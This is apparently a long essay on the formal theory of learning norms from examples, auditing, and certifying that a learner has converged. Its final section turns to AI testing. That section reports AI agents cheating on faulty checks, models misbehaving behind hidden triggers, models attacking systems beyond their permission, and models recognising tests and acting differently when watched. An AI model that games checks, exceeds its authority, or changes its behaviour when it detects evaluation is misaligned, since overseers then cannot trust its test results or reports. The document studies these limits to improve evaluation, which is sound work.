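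There is a proof that an auditor can succeed on a countable class of norms exactly when the class is identifiable from examples. If a learner can identify the norm, then at step t the auditor checks the system on the first t acts against the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, a faulty system fails the check as soon as the first t acts include a forbidden act that the system would do.

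We can turn a successful auditor into a learner by using it to audit a list of candidate norms. For each norm that fits the examples, the learner runs the auditor on a system that would do everything the norm permits. It guesses the first norm on the list that passes. A norm that forbids something the intended norm permits eventually stops fitting the examples. A norm that permits everything the intended norm does, and more, keeps fitting, but the auditor eventually rejects it. Only finitely many norms come before the intended one, so the learner eventually settles on it.

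For example, suppose a supplier sells toner only in packs of some unknown size, and an order is permitted if it is for a whole number of packs. If each pack contains two cartridges, a system may order in fours but not in threes. Karbasi and colleagues say that no auditor can succeed for this class, but this seems to be a mistake. An order for exactly one pack is a tell-tale set, so the class is identifiable, and by their own theorem an auditor can succeed. An auditor can't succeed for the earlier class, "at most one act is forbidden." If the system is prepared to do anything, the auditor has to work out from approvals alone whether some act is forbidden, and the patient adversary can mislead it forever.

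A learner that generates its own acts avoids this difficulty because it can limit itself to safe ones, whereas the auditor has to judge whatever the system would do.

A labelled stream makes auditing easy. The auditor checks whether the system would do each act marked forbidden, and rejects the system if it would. A faulty system would do at least one forbidden act, and that act eventually appears in the stream marked forbidden, so the auditor eventually rejects the system. This method doesn't use the norm class, so it works even when every norm is possible and the intended one can't be identified. However, only a rejection is final, because a system that has passed every check so far may still fail a later one.

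Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for methods such as RLHF, which use human feedback on bad outputs. They seem right that negative feedback is valuable, but the theorem requires every act to appear with a verdict, and comparisons between responses don't provide those verdicts.

### Avoiding a second set of acts

Sometimes approvals and bans come from different people. Suppose the manager approves orders that are useful, while the legal department reports orders that would break a contract. The manager may approve an order that the legal department later bans. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study this situation in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*. The learner eventually sees every approved act marked as wanted and every banned act marked as harmful. From some step on, it must produce only new acts that are wanted and not harmful. If there are only finitely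 many of those, it must eventually keep signalling that it has nothing safe to do.

Learning from the bans is harder than learning from a labelled stream, even though the bans are negative examples. A "permitted" label is final, whereas the legal department may still object to an act the manager has approved. The list of bans is incomplete at every stage, so the lack of an objection so far doesn't show that an act is permitted. Acts that are neither wanted nor harmful never appear.

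Suppose the manager wants orders from the firm's own warehouse and from any of the outside suppliers, which are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The legal department has banned either the first n outside suppliers, for some n, or all of them. As with spending caps, the adversary can report one more ban whenever the agent settles on a value of n. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no learner can always identify the safe norm. But the agent in this example can still act safely by always ordering from the warehouse.

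Their main theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification from examples. The proof assumes that some method can generate safely for any two classes. A learner can then use it to compare norms M and N by treating what M permits as wanted and what N permits as harmful. If the method produces an act that M permits and N forbids, M doesn't lie within N. If it signals that nothing is safe, M lies within N. The learner uses these comparisons to sort the norms that fit the examples, with narrower ones before wider ones, and guesses the first. This is supposed to solve the old problem that no example contradicts a norm that is too wide.

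The argument does not cover norms that differ by only finitely many acts, since the method may then signal that nothing is safe even though M permits a little more than N. The proof also has a gap when the class is infinite. It needs a step after which every comparison is right and every wrong norm ahead of the intended one has dropped out, but new norms keep joining the list, so there may be no such step. For example, if the firm has no spending cap and approvals rise slowly, some cap just above the approved amounts can always come first in the list.

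The negative conclusion still holds, because an adversary can defeat any supposed safe generator. In the direct argument by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, safe acts always seem to remain, but in the end every wanted act turns out to be harmful. The learner fails because it never settles on the signal that nothing is safe.

A change to the warehouse example shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on that signal. Suppose the warehouse can fill either a limited number of orders or any number. The adversary first makes it look as if the warehouse can fill n orders and the first n outside suppliers are banned. Once all n warehouse orders have appeared, the only new safe orders come from later suppliers, so the agent must eventually place one. The adversary then raises n far enough to ban that supplier too, and repeats the process. If this goes on forever, the warehouse can fill any number of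 orders and every outside supplier is banned, so the agent has placed infinitely many banned orders even though safe ones were always available. If the agent instead refuses to order from outside suppliers again, the adversary stops raising n, and the agent never finds the safe orders that remain.

Safe generation is possible when infinitely many acts are both wanted and harmless, whichever candidate sets of wanted and harmful acts are correct. The learner can then choose acts from the narrowest candidate set of wanted acts and avoid those in the widest candidate set of harmful acts. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also report that the problem is tractable if only finitely many wanted acts are harmful. They conclude that narrow definitions of safety are achievable, but that a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation impossible.

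### Copying only approved conduct

The simplest way to guarantee enough safe acts is to let the agent decline. If declining is permitted in every situation, an agent that always declines meets the formal standard from the first step, but it is useless, so the hard part is being helpful as well. Some norms don't always permit declining. For example, if the agent is responsible for the office's first-aid supplies, doing nothing may be forbidden.

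A cautious agent that tries to be useful by doing only what people have already approved still can't repeat an approved act exactly, because the situation has changed. Because the norm class includes the end-of-year rule, an approval in November doesn't settle whether the same order is permitted in January.

The theorem about generation partly avoids this problem by letting the learner choose the situation along with the act. A learner asked for a new permitted order could name one for the following Tuesday, but a working agent has to handle the request it is given. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a setting closer to the agent's, where the adversary supplies the beginning of each output and the learner has to complete it. An agent that must handle every kind of request can't limit itself to the few kinds it understands best, even if it needs only one permitted response to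 each.

Copying works best when the approved acts have a large closure. With spending caps, the agent can place any order up to the highest approved amount and be right immediately, rather than only in the limit. Mansouri and colleagues study when a learner can know that its output is safe in this way. Outside the closure, the agent has to take a chance, ask or decline. How often this happens depends on which exceptions the class of possible norms allows. If any single order might be an exception, every new order lies outside the closure, and an agent that acts only when all the remaining norms agree would have to ask about each one.

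## Can anyone tell when the learner has converged?

Most of the guarantees so far establish that a learner will be right from some step on, but not which step. Anyone who relies on the learner would like to know whether it has reached that step. An example with just two candidate norms shows why this is hard to tell.

Suppose the norm is either "weekday orders only" or "orders on any day," and the agent sees only approvals. It guesses the weekday rule until the manager approves a weekend order. If the weekday rule is right, the agent is correct from the first day and never changes its guess, but no finite record can prove it correct, because every approval also fits the wider rule. If the wider rule is right, the agent's first guess is wrong, but a single weekend approval corrects it and proves the wider rule.

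The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. In Gierasimczuk's terms, a learner that identifies the norm in the limit ends up with a stable true belief, while one that identifies it finitely gains knowledge that no later evidence can overturn.

If the approvals were random, the size principle would favor the weekday rule more with each one, but it would never prove it.

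### A record that fits only one norm

In finite identification, the learner gives a single answer, which must be right, so it needs a stricter kind of tell-tale set. A *definite tell-tale set* for a norm N is a finite set of acts that N permits and that no other norm in the class permits in full. An ordinary tell-tale set rules out only the norms narrower than N. A $200 order is an ordinary tell-tale set for a $200 cap, but not a definite one if the cap might be $300.

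*Inductive Inference with Bounded Mind Changes* (Mukouchi, 1992) shows that an algorithm can finitely identify a class of norms from examples if and only if some algorithm can compute a definite tell-tale set for every norm in the class. The algorithm that computes these sets must finish listing each one and stop, whereas for identification in the limit it could list a tell-tale set without ever indicating that the list was complete.

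Definite tell-tale sets are necessary even for a learner with unlimited computing power. A stopping rule is any method that examines the record so far and either waits or outputs a final answer. Suppose some norm N in the class has no definite tell-tale set, and the adversary shows examples from a stream for N. If the rule never outputs N, it fails on N. If it does, the record at that point contains finitely many acts, and N permits them all. Since these acts aren't a definite tell-tale set, some other norm M in the class also permits them all. The adversary can then continue the record as a stream for M, which makes the rule's final answer wrong.

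This proof covers every rule that depends only on the record, such as stopping after a million examples or after a year without a mind change. Inspecting the learner's internal workings doesn't help if they depend only on the same record. Someone who already knew the norm could determine whether the learner has converged on it by answering an equivalence query, but few people can answer one.

With labelled data, the learner needs, for each norm, a finite set of permitted acts and a finite set of forbidden acts that together rule out every other norm in the class. The same argument shows that no stopping rule works without these sets.

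A learner can work out its definite tell-tale sets in advance and wait for one to appear. *On the Complexity of Conclusive Update* (2013) introduces these "preset learners." In an example adapted from Gierasimczuk, an agent knows that one of four lists contains exactly the items it may buy.

| Permitted items | Smallest sets of approvals that prove the norm |
|---|---|
| Mugs, pens, paper | Mugs and paper, or pens and paper |
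| Lamps, paper, toner | Lamps |
| Mugs, pens, toner | Mugs and toner, or pens and toner |
| Paper, chairs | Chairs |

If the second list is right, approvals for paper and toner together prove it, but a single approval for a lamp would have been enough. Gierasimczuk shows that for finite classes of finite norms, it is easy to find a set of examples that proves which norm is right but would not if any example were removed. Finding the smallest such set is *NP-complete*, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For some infinite classes, an algorithm can always reach certainty, but not always as soon as the record contains enough evidence.

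### Looking for the forbidden act

If one norm lies strictly within another, the narrower one has no definite tell-tale set, because the wider one permits all the same acts. In *Finite identification with positive and with complete data*, de Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove that a learner can finitely identify a finite class from examples exactly when no norm in it lies within another. The learner waits until it has seen, for each rival norm, a permitted act that the rival forbids.

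If the class of possible norms is infinite, the learner may never be certain it has converged, even when no norm lies within another. For example, if each norm forbids exactly one act, infinitely many norms fit any finite set of examples of permitted acts. If each norm instead permits exactly one act, the first example identifies the norm.

Membership queries help when exactly one act is forbidden. The agent asks about acts 1, 2, 3 and so on. If act 4 is the forbidden one, the fourth answer leaves only one possible norm. The agent can't predict how many questions it will need, but it can tell when it has finished.

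Now suppose that at most one act is forbidden. If one is, the agent finds it and becomes certain in the same way. If none is, every answer is "permitted." After a million such answers, the norm that forbids act 1,000,001 still fits, so the agent never becomes certain. The same problem arises when an agent learns a spending cap from labelled data and there may be no cap. If orders come in whole hundreds, an approval at $300 and a refusal at $400 prove that the cap is $300, but no finite number of approvals proves that there is no cap.

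For some classes of norms, a learner can never be certain that it has converged, whichever norm is right. Two norms are neighbors if they disagree about exactly one act. A labelled record can distinguish two neighbors only if it includes that act. A finite record includes finitely many acts, so it can't rule out every neighbor of a norm that has infinitely many in the class. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove a version of this for neighbors that permit one more act. In the class of general rules with any finite list of exceptions, every rule has infinitely many neighbors, because any further act might be an exception. A learner can identify every rule in this class from a labelled stream, but it can never prove that it has found the right one.

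### Certifying conduct instead of the norm

The agent may not need to prove the whole norm. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually produces only permitted acts, but it gets no sign that it has reached that point. Mansouri and colleagues study when a learner can have one. After each example, their learner outputs an infinite set of acts it is prepared to do, and it may also give a signal, called a certificate. *Certifiable generation* has two requirements:

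- The learner gives the signal only if every norm that still fits the record permits everything in its output.
- Whichever norm is right, and in whatever order the examples come, the learner eventually gives the signal.

They prove that this is possible if and only if each norm N has a finite set T of permitted acts such that all the norms that permit T have infinitely many permitted acts in common. If this condition holds, the learner can output the acts that all the remaining norms permit and give the signal whenever there are infinitely many of them, as there always are once T has appeared. Conversely, if a learner succeeds, the acts in the record when it first gives the signal can serve as T.

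An agent can have a certificate without being able to identify the norm. For example, if the class consists of spending caps and "no cap", every norm in it permits $100 orders on infinitely many days, so the agent can certify those orders before it sees any examples.

The reverse is also possible. If exactly one act is forbidden, a learner can identify the norm from examples of permitted acts. But the only acts permitted by every norm still consistent with those examples are the ones it has already seen, so it never has an infinite set of acts to certify.

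Between certifiable generation and generation in the limit is *stable generation*. Here the learner's output must eventually stop changing and contain only permitted acts, but the learner doesn't have to know that this has happened. A certifiable learner can always be made stable by keeping its output fixed after the first signal. The strictest standard, *uniform generation*, requires the learner to be right after a fixed number of different examples, whichever norm is right. Mansouri and colleagues prove that each standard is strictly harder to meet than the next, using classes like these:

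| Strictest standard met | Example |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Spending caps together with "no cap" |
| Certifiable | Norm n permits everything from supplier n and the first n items on a shared list |
| Stable | Exactly one act is forbidden |
| In the limit | At most one act is forbidden |

In the supplier example, the adversary can start with as many items from the shared list as it likes, provided n is large enough. After it has shown m items, every norm numbered m or higher still fits, and those m items are the only acts that all of these norms permit. So no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the norm. But the list items eventually run out, and the first order from supplier n identifies it.

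A learner can't be stable when at most one act is forbidden. If nothing is forbidden, a stable learner must reach a finite record after which no further example changes its output. That output includes an act that isn't in the record. If that act is the forbidden one, the adversary can show the same record and then every other act, and the learner will never remove the forbidden act from its output.

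Mansouri and colleagues also give an exact condition for stable generation. Each norm must be assigned a finite set of acts that it permits. Norms assigned the same set must have infinitely many permitted acts in common, and if two norms each permit the other's whole set, the sets must be the same. When exactly one act is forbidden, we can meet this condition by assigning the norm that forbids act n the set of acts with lower numbers. For example, the set for the norm that forbids act 6 includes act 4, so the norm that forbids act 4 doesn't permit that whole set.

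### What queries can certify

With membership queries, certifiable generation requires two finite sets for each norm N, one of acts it permits and one of acts it forbids. All norms that agree with N on both sets must have infinitely many permitted acts in common. If every possible norm forbids exactly one act, the act N forbids is enough. If the possible norms forbid at most one act each and N forbids none, no finite sets are enough.

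Queries make stability much easier. For any countable class of infinite norms, the agent can ask about every act in turn and use the first norm on its list that permits no act it has learned is forbidden. Every norm that permits a forbidden act is eventually ruled out. The agent therefore settles on the first norm on the list that permits only what the intended norm permits, but it doesn't know that it has settled.

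Some classes are identifiable from examples but not certifiable even with queries. Mansouri and colleagues construct one, which can be adapted to an office setting. Purchase requests are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each goes to one of two suppliers, Smith or Jones. Either every request must go to Smith, or exactly one must go to Jones and the rest to Smith. The agent guesses "always Smith" until it sees an approved order from Jones, which identifies the exception, so it changes its guess at most once.

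But suppose every request should go to Smith. The agent is correct from the start, and every answer confirms this. After any finite number of questions, each request it hasn't asked about might still be the exception. The only acts that all the remaining norms permit are the finitely many orders it has checked, so it can't certify even an infinite part of its conduct.

The agent would do better if the exception applied to a product instead of a single request. One approval for pens from Smith would then show that Smith may fill all later requests for pens. The agent might never know the rule for every product, but it could certify any number of orders for the products it had checked. It can certify conduct in a new case only if the norm class links that case to ones it has already seen.

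### Do bounds help?

A limit on the number of mind changes can sometimes make the learner certain. If a learner needs at most two mind changes and has already made two, its current guess must be right. Suppose the possible caps are $100, $200 and $300, and an agent guesses the highest amount it has seen approved. If it starts at $100 and later sees approved orders at $200 and then $300, it has made both changes and can be certain. If the cap is $100, the agent is right from the start, but it never changes its guess and never becomes certain.

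Mukouchi proves that if a class contains a chain of n + 1 norms, each strictly within the next, any learner that identifies the class from examples needs at least n mind changes in the worst case. The adversary moves up the chain, as it did with the spending caps. Some identifiable classes contain chains of every finite length, so no fixed number of mind changes is enough to identify them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure for finding the limit on mind changes. The procedure removes every hypothesis that some finite record could prove, then repeats with the remaining hypotheses. With the three caps, it removes $300 first, then $200, then $100. If removing everything takes r rounds, a learner needs at most r − 1 mind changes. If exactly one act is forbidden and the learner sees only examples, no record proves any norm, so the procedure removes nothing and there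 is no limit.

The limit on mind changes can also depend on the data. If the norm is a minimum number of days' notice, for example, no limit holds in advance, but after a first approval with 30 days' notice, the agent can change its mind at most 30 more times. Learning theorists describe such limits with *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The agent's counter starts at ω, the first infinite ordinal, drops to 30 after that approval, and drops again with every mind change. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so the agent must eventually stop changing its mind.

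If furniture has a separate minimum, the counter can start at ω + ω. The first ordinary approval might lower it to ω + 30. The first furniture approval then replaces the remaining ω with a finite number. This guarantees that the agent will converge, but the agent can't prove from the counter that it has converged until the counter reaches zero. A counter at 3 may stay there forever if the manager requires three days' notice.

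The agent could count examples instead, since a fixed number is always enough to generate safely from a finite class. That number can be very large, as in this example adapted from Arenas and colleagues. The acts are ordered shopping lists of items chosen from ten numbered products. One norm permits lists that include each odd-numbered product at most once and each even-numbered product at least once. The other norm swaps these requirements. The lists that fit both norms are those that include every product exactly once, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 of them.

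The adversary can show all of these lists before showing a list that only one norm permits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this kind of situation to distinguish the number of mistakes from the time of the last one. The agent can safely produce lists that fit both norms until the adversary has shown them all. The agent then has to guess, and the adversary can make that guess wrong. This is the agent's only mistake, but it may come after 3,628,800 correct lists.

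For some kinds of norm, no algorithm can calculate how many examples are enough. Arenas and colleagues prove this for pairs of infinite norms described by *context-free grammars*, which can express rules such as "refunds must not outnumber purchases." Their proof turns any computer program into two grammars. Each grammar checks half of the steps in a supposed record of a complete run, so a record fits both grammars only if the program really runs that way. Each step also has a marker with two possible values, so if the program halts after t steps, exactly 2^t records fit both grammars.

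Suppose an algorithm could always calculate a sufficient number of examples, m. We could choose t so that 2^t is at least m. If the program halted after t steps or more, at least m records would fit both norms, and m examples might not be enough. So the program must halt in fewer than t steps or not at all, and running it for that long would show which. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. (If one of the grammars permits only finitely many records, an algorithm can count them and find a limit on t that way.)

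When the agent sees an example that one of these two norms forbids, it knows that the other is right. But no algorithm can set a deadline for every such pair by which the agent is sure to have seen an example like this.

### Which questions can evidence settle?

The philosopher Kevin Kelly classifies questions by the kind of answer that evidence can guarantee. A claim is *verifiable* if some finite part of the record will prove it whenever it is true, and *refutable* if some finite part will contradict it whenever it is false. A question is *decidable in the limit* if some method eventually settles on the right answer, with or without proof. The table applies these terms to a labelled stream when every norm is possible.

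| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 4 is forbidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some act is forbidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| No act is forbidden | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only finitely many acts are forbidden | No | No | No |

For the last claim, the adversary shows permitted acts until the agent answers "finitely many," then shows a forbidden act and starts again. If this continues forever, infinitely many acts are forbidden, but the agent keeps returning to the wrong answer.

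The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kelly's condition for when a method can settle on the one true hypothesis in a list of competing hypotheses. It can do so if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable series of refutable claims joined by "or." For example, "finitely many acts are forbidden" means that at most one is forbidden, or at most two, or at most three, and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. "Infinitely many acts are forbidden" has no such form if every norm is possible. But if the agent knows that either finitely many acts are forbidden or finitely many are permitted, both hypotheses have this form, and the question becomes decidable in the limit.

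The claim that the learner's current hypothesis is right is refutable on a labelled stream, because a wrong hypothesis eventually conflicts with a label. It is verifiable only if some finite record would rule out every other norm. On an examples-only stream, the claim may not be refutable, because no approval contradicts a hypothesis that permits too much.

A second system could monitor the learner and report convergence whenever the learner's guess is the same as at the previous step. If the learner does converge, these reports are all correct from some point on. But the second system can't determine when that point has been reached, and a third system monitoring the second would have the same problem.

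### What if the class is finite?

Real people and machines can distinguish only finitely many norms, but that doesn't always remove these difficulties. If one norm lies within another, a learner given only examples still can't always be certain which is correct. With labelled data, a finite class always allows certainty. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove this by choosing, for each rival norm, one act on which it disagrees with the true norm, so at most N − 1 well-chosen verdicts are enough for a class of N norms.

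Even so, certainty can take a long time. Suppose there are a million possible orders and the manager forbids at most one, so the class has 1,000,001 norms. To prove that nothing is forbidden, the agent needs a verdict on all million orders, because any order without a verdict could be the forbidden one.

Other classes of about the same size need far fewer verdicts. If 20 conditions might matter and the norm can require any combination of them, there are 1,048,576 possible norms, but 21 well-chosen verdicts are always enough. Suppose the manager requires only that an order cost less than $100 and come from the usual supplier. If the manager approves an order that meets these two conditions and fails the other 18, none of the 18 can be necessary. If the manager then refuses one order that fails only the price condition and another that fails only the supplier condition, both conditions must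 be necessary, and the agent is certain of the norm after three verdicts.

Certifying conduct can take even less feedback. Mansouri and colleagues prove that in a finite class of infinite norms, one well-chosen example is always enough for certifiable generation. Only finitely many groups of norms include the true norm N and share finitely many permitted acts. N permits infinitely many acts, so it permits at least one that none of these groups share. If that act is the example, the norms consistent with it share infinitely many permitted acts. In the shopping-list case, an agent shown one list that only the true norm permits would not have to wait through more than three million others.

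But someone has to choose the right example, and approvals in ordinary work come as the work requires them. Sometimes the decisive case can't arise until later. No real order before January, for instance, can distinguish the end-of-year rule from the same rule without an end date. The agent could ask in November whether it may buy paper in January, and a reliable answer would settle the question, but it would first have to realize that the date might matter.

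Any certificate also depends on the norm class. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove that if labelled data can bring certainty for every norm in a class, one can always add another norm without losing this property. But the larger class may require a longer record. Suppose the manager also forbids orders from a supplier that is suing the firm, but no norm in the agent's class mentions lawsuits. The three verdicts still leave only one norm in the class, so the agent treats that norm as correct, although it permits orders that the manager forbids.

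## Do tests show which norm a trained system has learned?

In Gold's game the learner names its guess after every example, so anyone who knew the intended norm could check the guess. A trained AI system doesn't name a norm, and whatever norm it follows depends on a huge number of parameters that nobody can simply read as a rule. If we ask the system what its rule is, the answer is only more behavior. This leaves two unknowns, which norm people intend and which norm the system follows, and the second would remain even if the office manager wrote down the intended norm in full.

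Karbasi and colleagues studied an auditor that could ask whether a system would do any particular act and always got a true answer. Real testers have to put the system in a situation and watch what it does, so the test is part of the situation.

### Systems that pass the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyzes what tests can reveal if a system's behavior can depend on signs of being tested, such as a typical test format. The analysis applies even if the signs are unreliable and the system responds to them out of a habit learned in training, with no intent to deceive.

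The theorem assumes that testers see only finitely many interactions, that some possible systems respond to signs of testing, and that at least two possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro calls this situation *normative indistinguishability*. Any set of test results is as likely from one such system as from another, so no analysis of the results can show which one was tested.

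The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. But signs of testing make the problem worse than an ordinary shortage of tests. An act includes its situation, so ordering a lamp in a test and ordering the same lamp at work are different acts. Testers can check a million lamp orders without checking any of the kind made at work.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in the tests, but appear only half the time in later use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Outside the tests, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro designed the agents to behave this way,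 so the results illustrate the theorem but aren't evidence about real systems. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently with and without an explicit test signal, which shows that such systems can exist.

If a system can't tell tests from real use at all, its behavior can't depend on the difference. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit for the cases in between. Let I be the information that everything the system observes carries about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and suppose tests and real use are equally likely. Then the probability of any act can differ between them by at most

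√(2I).

If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. A difference of that size may be acceptable when the act is ordering paper late, but not when the act is disastrous, so even very weak signs can matter.

### What training leaves open

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned in the same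 way, gave harmful answers about 50% of the time.

The training examples fit the rule "write insecure code," but they also fit a broader rule, something like "act against the user's interests." When the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching, the broad effect didn't appear. So what the model learned depended on the user's request as well as the code.

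Whether testers noticed the problem depended on how they asked. Some fine-tuned models seemed fine on the original questions but gave harmful answers when they had to answer in a Python format like their training examples. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A tester who didn't know the trigger might never find the problem.

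These results come from a small set of questions, with another AI model judging the answers, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not predict harm in practice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which applies a new benchmark to eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, also points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

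Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model fine-tuned on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. Another model trained on these sequences could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A system's behavior can also change greatly without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the checks and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, labeled accepted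 or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect depended on the model. Among GPT-4.1 agents, one accepted cheat by a teammate in the file raised cheating from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The two models therefore looked fairly similar when the file contained no accepted cheat.

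Even these results don't show which rule the agents were following. Vaid suggests that they took acceptance as permission. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. The file also showed the agents a method that worked.

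Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, where no teammate's work was visible: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty check, so the rates may be very different for other kinds of work.

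### When systems recognize tests

AI developers publish *system cards*, reports that describe their safety tests of new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with very difficult hacking problems, in which the model could instead attack a service it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in other situations.

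The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

However, Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real environment. *Evaluation awareness*, a system's recognition that it may be in a test, can therefore make a system look worse than it is, as well as better.

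Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Anthropic has had the same problem. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often recognized all three scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior in them to be representative. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. In terms of Santos-Grueiro's limit, the signs carry enough information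 to allow a large difference in behavior, but that information may have little effect on what the model does.

### Checking a program against a known norm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no general method can confirm that an agent complies with a norm, even when the manager has written down the whole norm and the agent is an ordinary program whose code anyone can read.

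Suppose the norm is that a program must never order from a banned supplier. If a program breaks this norm, running it for long enough will reveal the order and prove the violation. But no method can confirm compliance by eventually approving every compliant program and never approving any other. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and, only if it finishes, orders from the banned supplier. This program complies exactly when the computation runs forever, so a method that confirmed compliance would also confirm that a computation never finishes whenever that is true. Since we can already confirm that a computation finishes by running it, the method would let us solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

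One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and does the forbidden act if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A million steps of testing reveal nothing wrong with the program, but someone would have to prove the conjecture to confirm that it complies.

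A duty without a deadline is even harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every request, a request that is still unanswered never proves a violation, because the answer may come later. Reading the code doesn't always help either. A program that runs some computation first and answers only if it finishes violates the duty exactly when the computation runs forever. Another program responds to request number n by running the computation for n steps and answering unless it has finished by then, so it fulfills the duty exactly when the computation runs forever. No method can confirm every case in which a computation runs forever, so none can confirm every violation or every case of compliance.

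A deadline helps tests detect violations. If an agent has to answer each request in an endless queue within a day, one late answer proves a violation, but no record of punctual answers proves that the agent will never be late.

Pérez-Acle's limit applies even when all the code is visible. The code and the norm together determine whether the program complies, but no computation can work out the answer in every case. Santos-Grueiro's testers lack information instead. Both systems produce the same results, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help the testers, though seeing inside the systems might.

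Pérez-Acle's theorem is about covering every program, but many programs are easy to approve, such as one that contains no instruction to place an order. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% did the forbidden act, and a 128-step test caught all the violations that Pérez-Acle could identify. Most hard cases are programs that someone designed to be hard.

If the norm covers only a program's first T steps, running the program for T steps shows whether it complies. But a checker that is right about every program can't always be much faster than that. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then breaks the norm if the checker predicts compliance and complies if it predicts a violation. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, its prediction is wrong.

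### What else could narrow the possibilities?

A system's behavior in tests lets us rule out some behavior elsewhere if we can assume enough about the system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system chooses the option it expects to score best on a known measure, and that it has learned the true effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it. They then ask which decisions we can rule out for the system once that environment changes in a specific way.

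In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Among the patients it has seen, 40% have good blood pressure. The first treatment works for all of that 40%, and the second works for half of them. The system will now treat patients who all have good blood pressure because of another drug. We don't know what it expects for the 60% whose blood pressure would be poor without that drug, so it might expect the first treatment to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and the second for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice.

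If 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and the success rates among them were the same, the ranges would be 90% to 100% and 45% to 55%. We could then be sure that the system would choose the first treatment. The more often the new conditions occurred in the observed data, the narrower the ranges.

This answer is useful when we know the system's goal but not what it believes about the world, and less useful when we are trying to find out the goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can't tell from behavior alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

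Examining a system's internals can give direct evidence about which norm it follows, though not about which norm people intend. Betley and colleagues describe work by other researchers who found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated requests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

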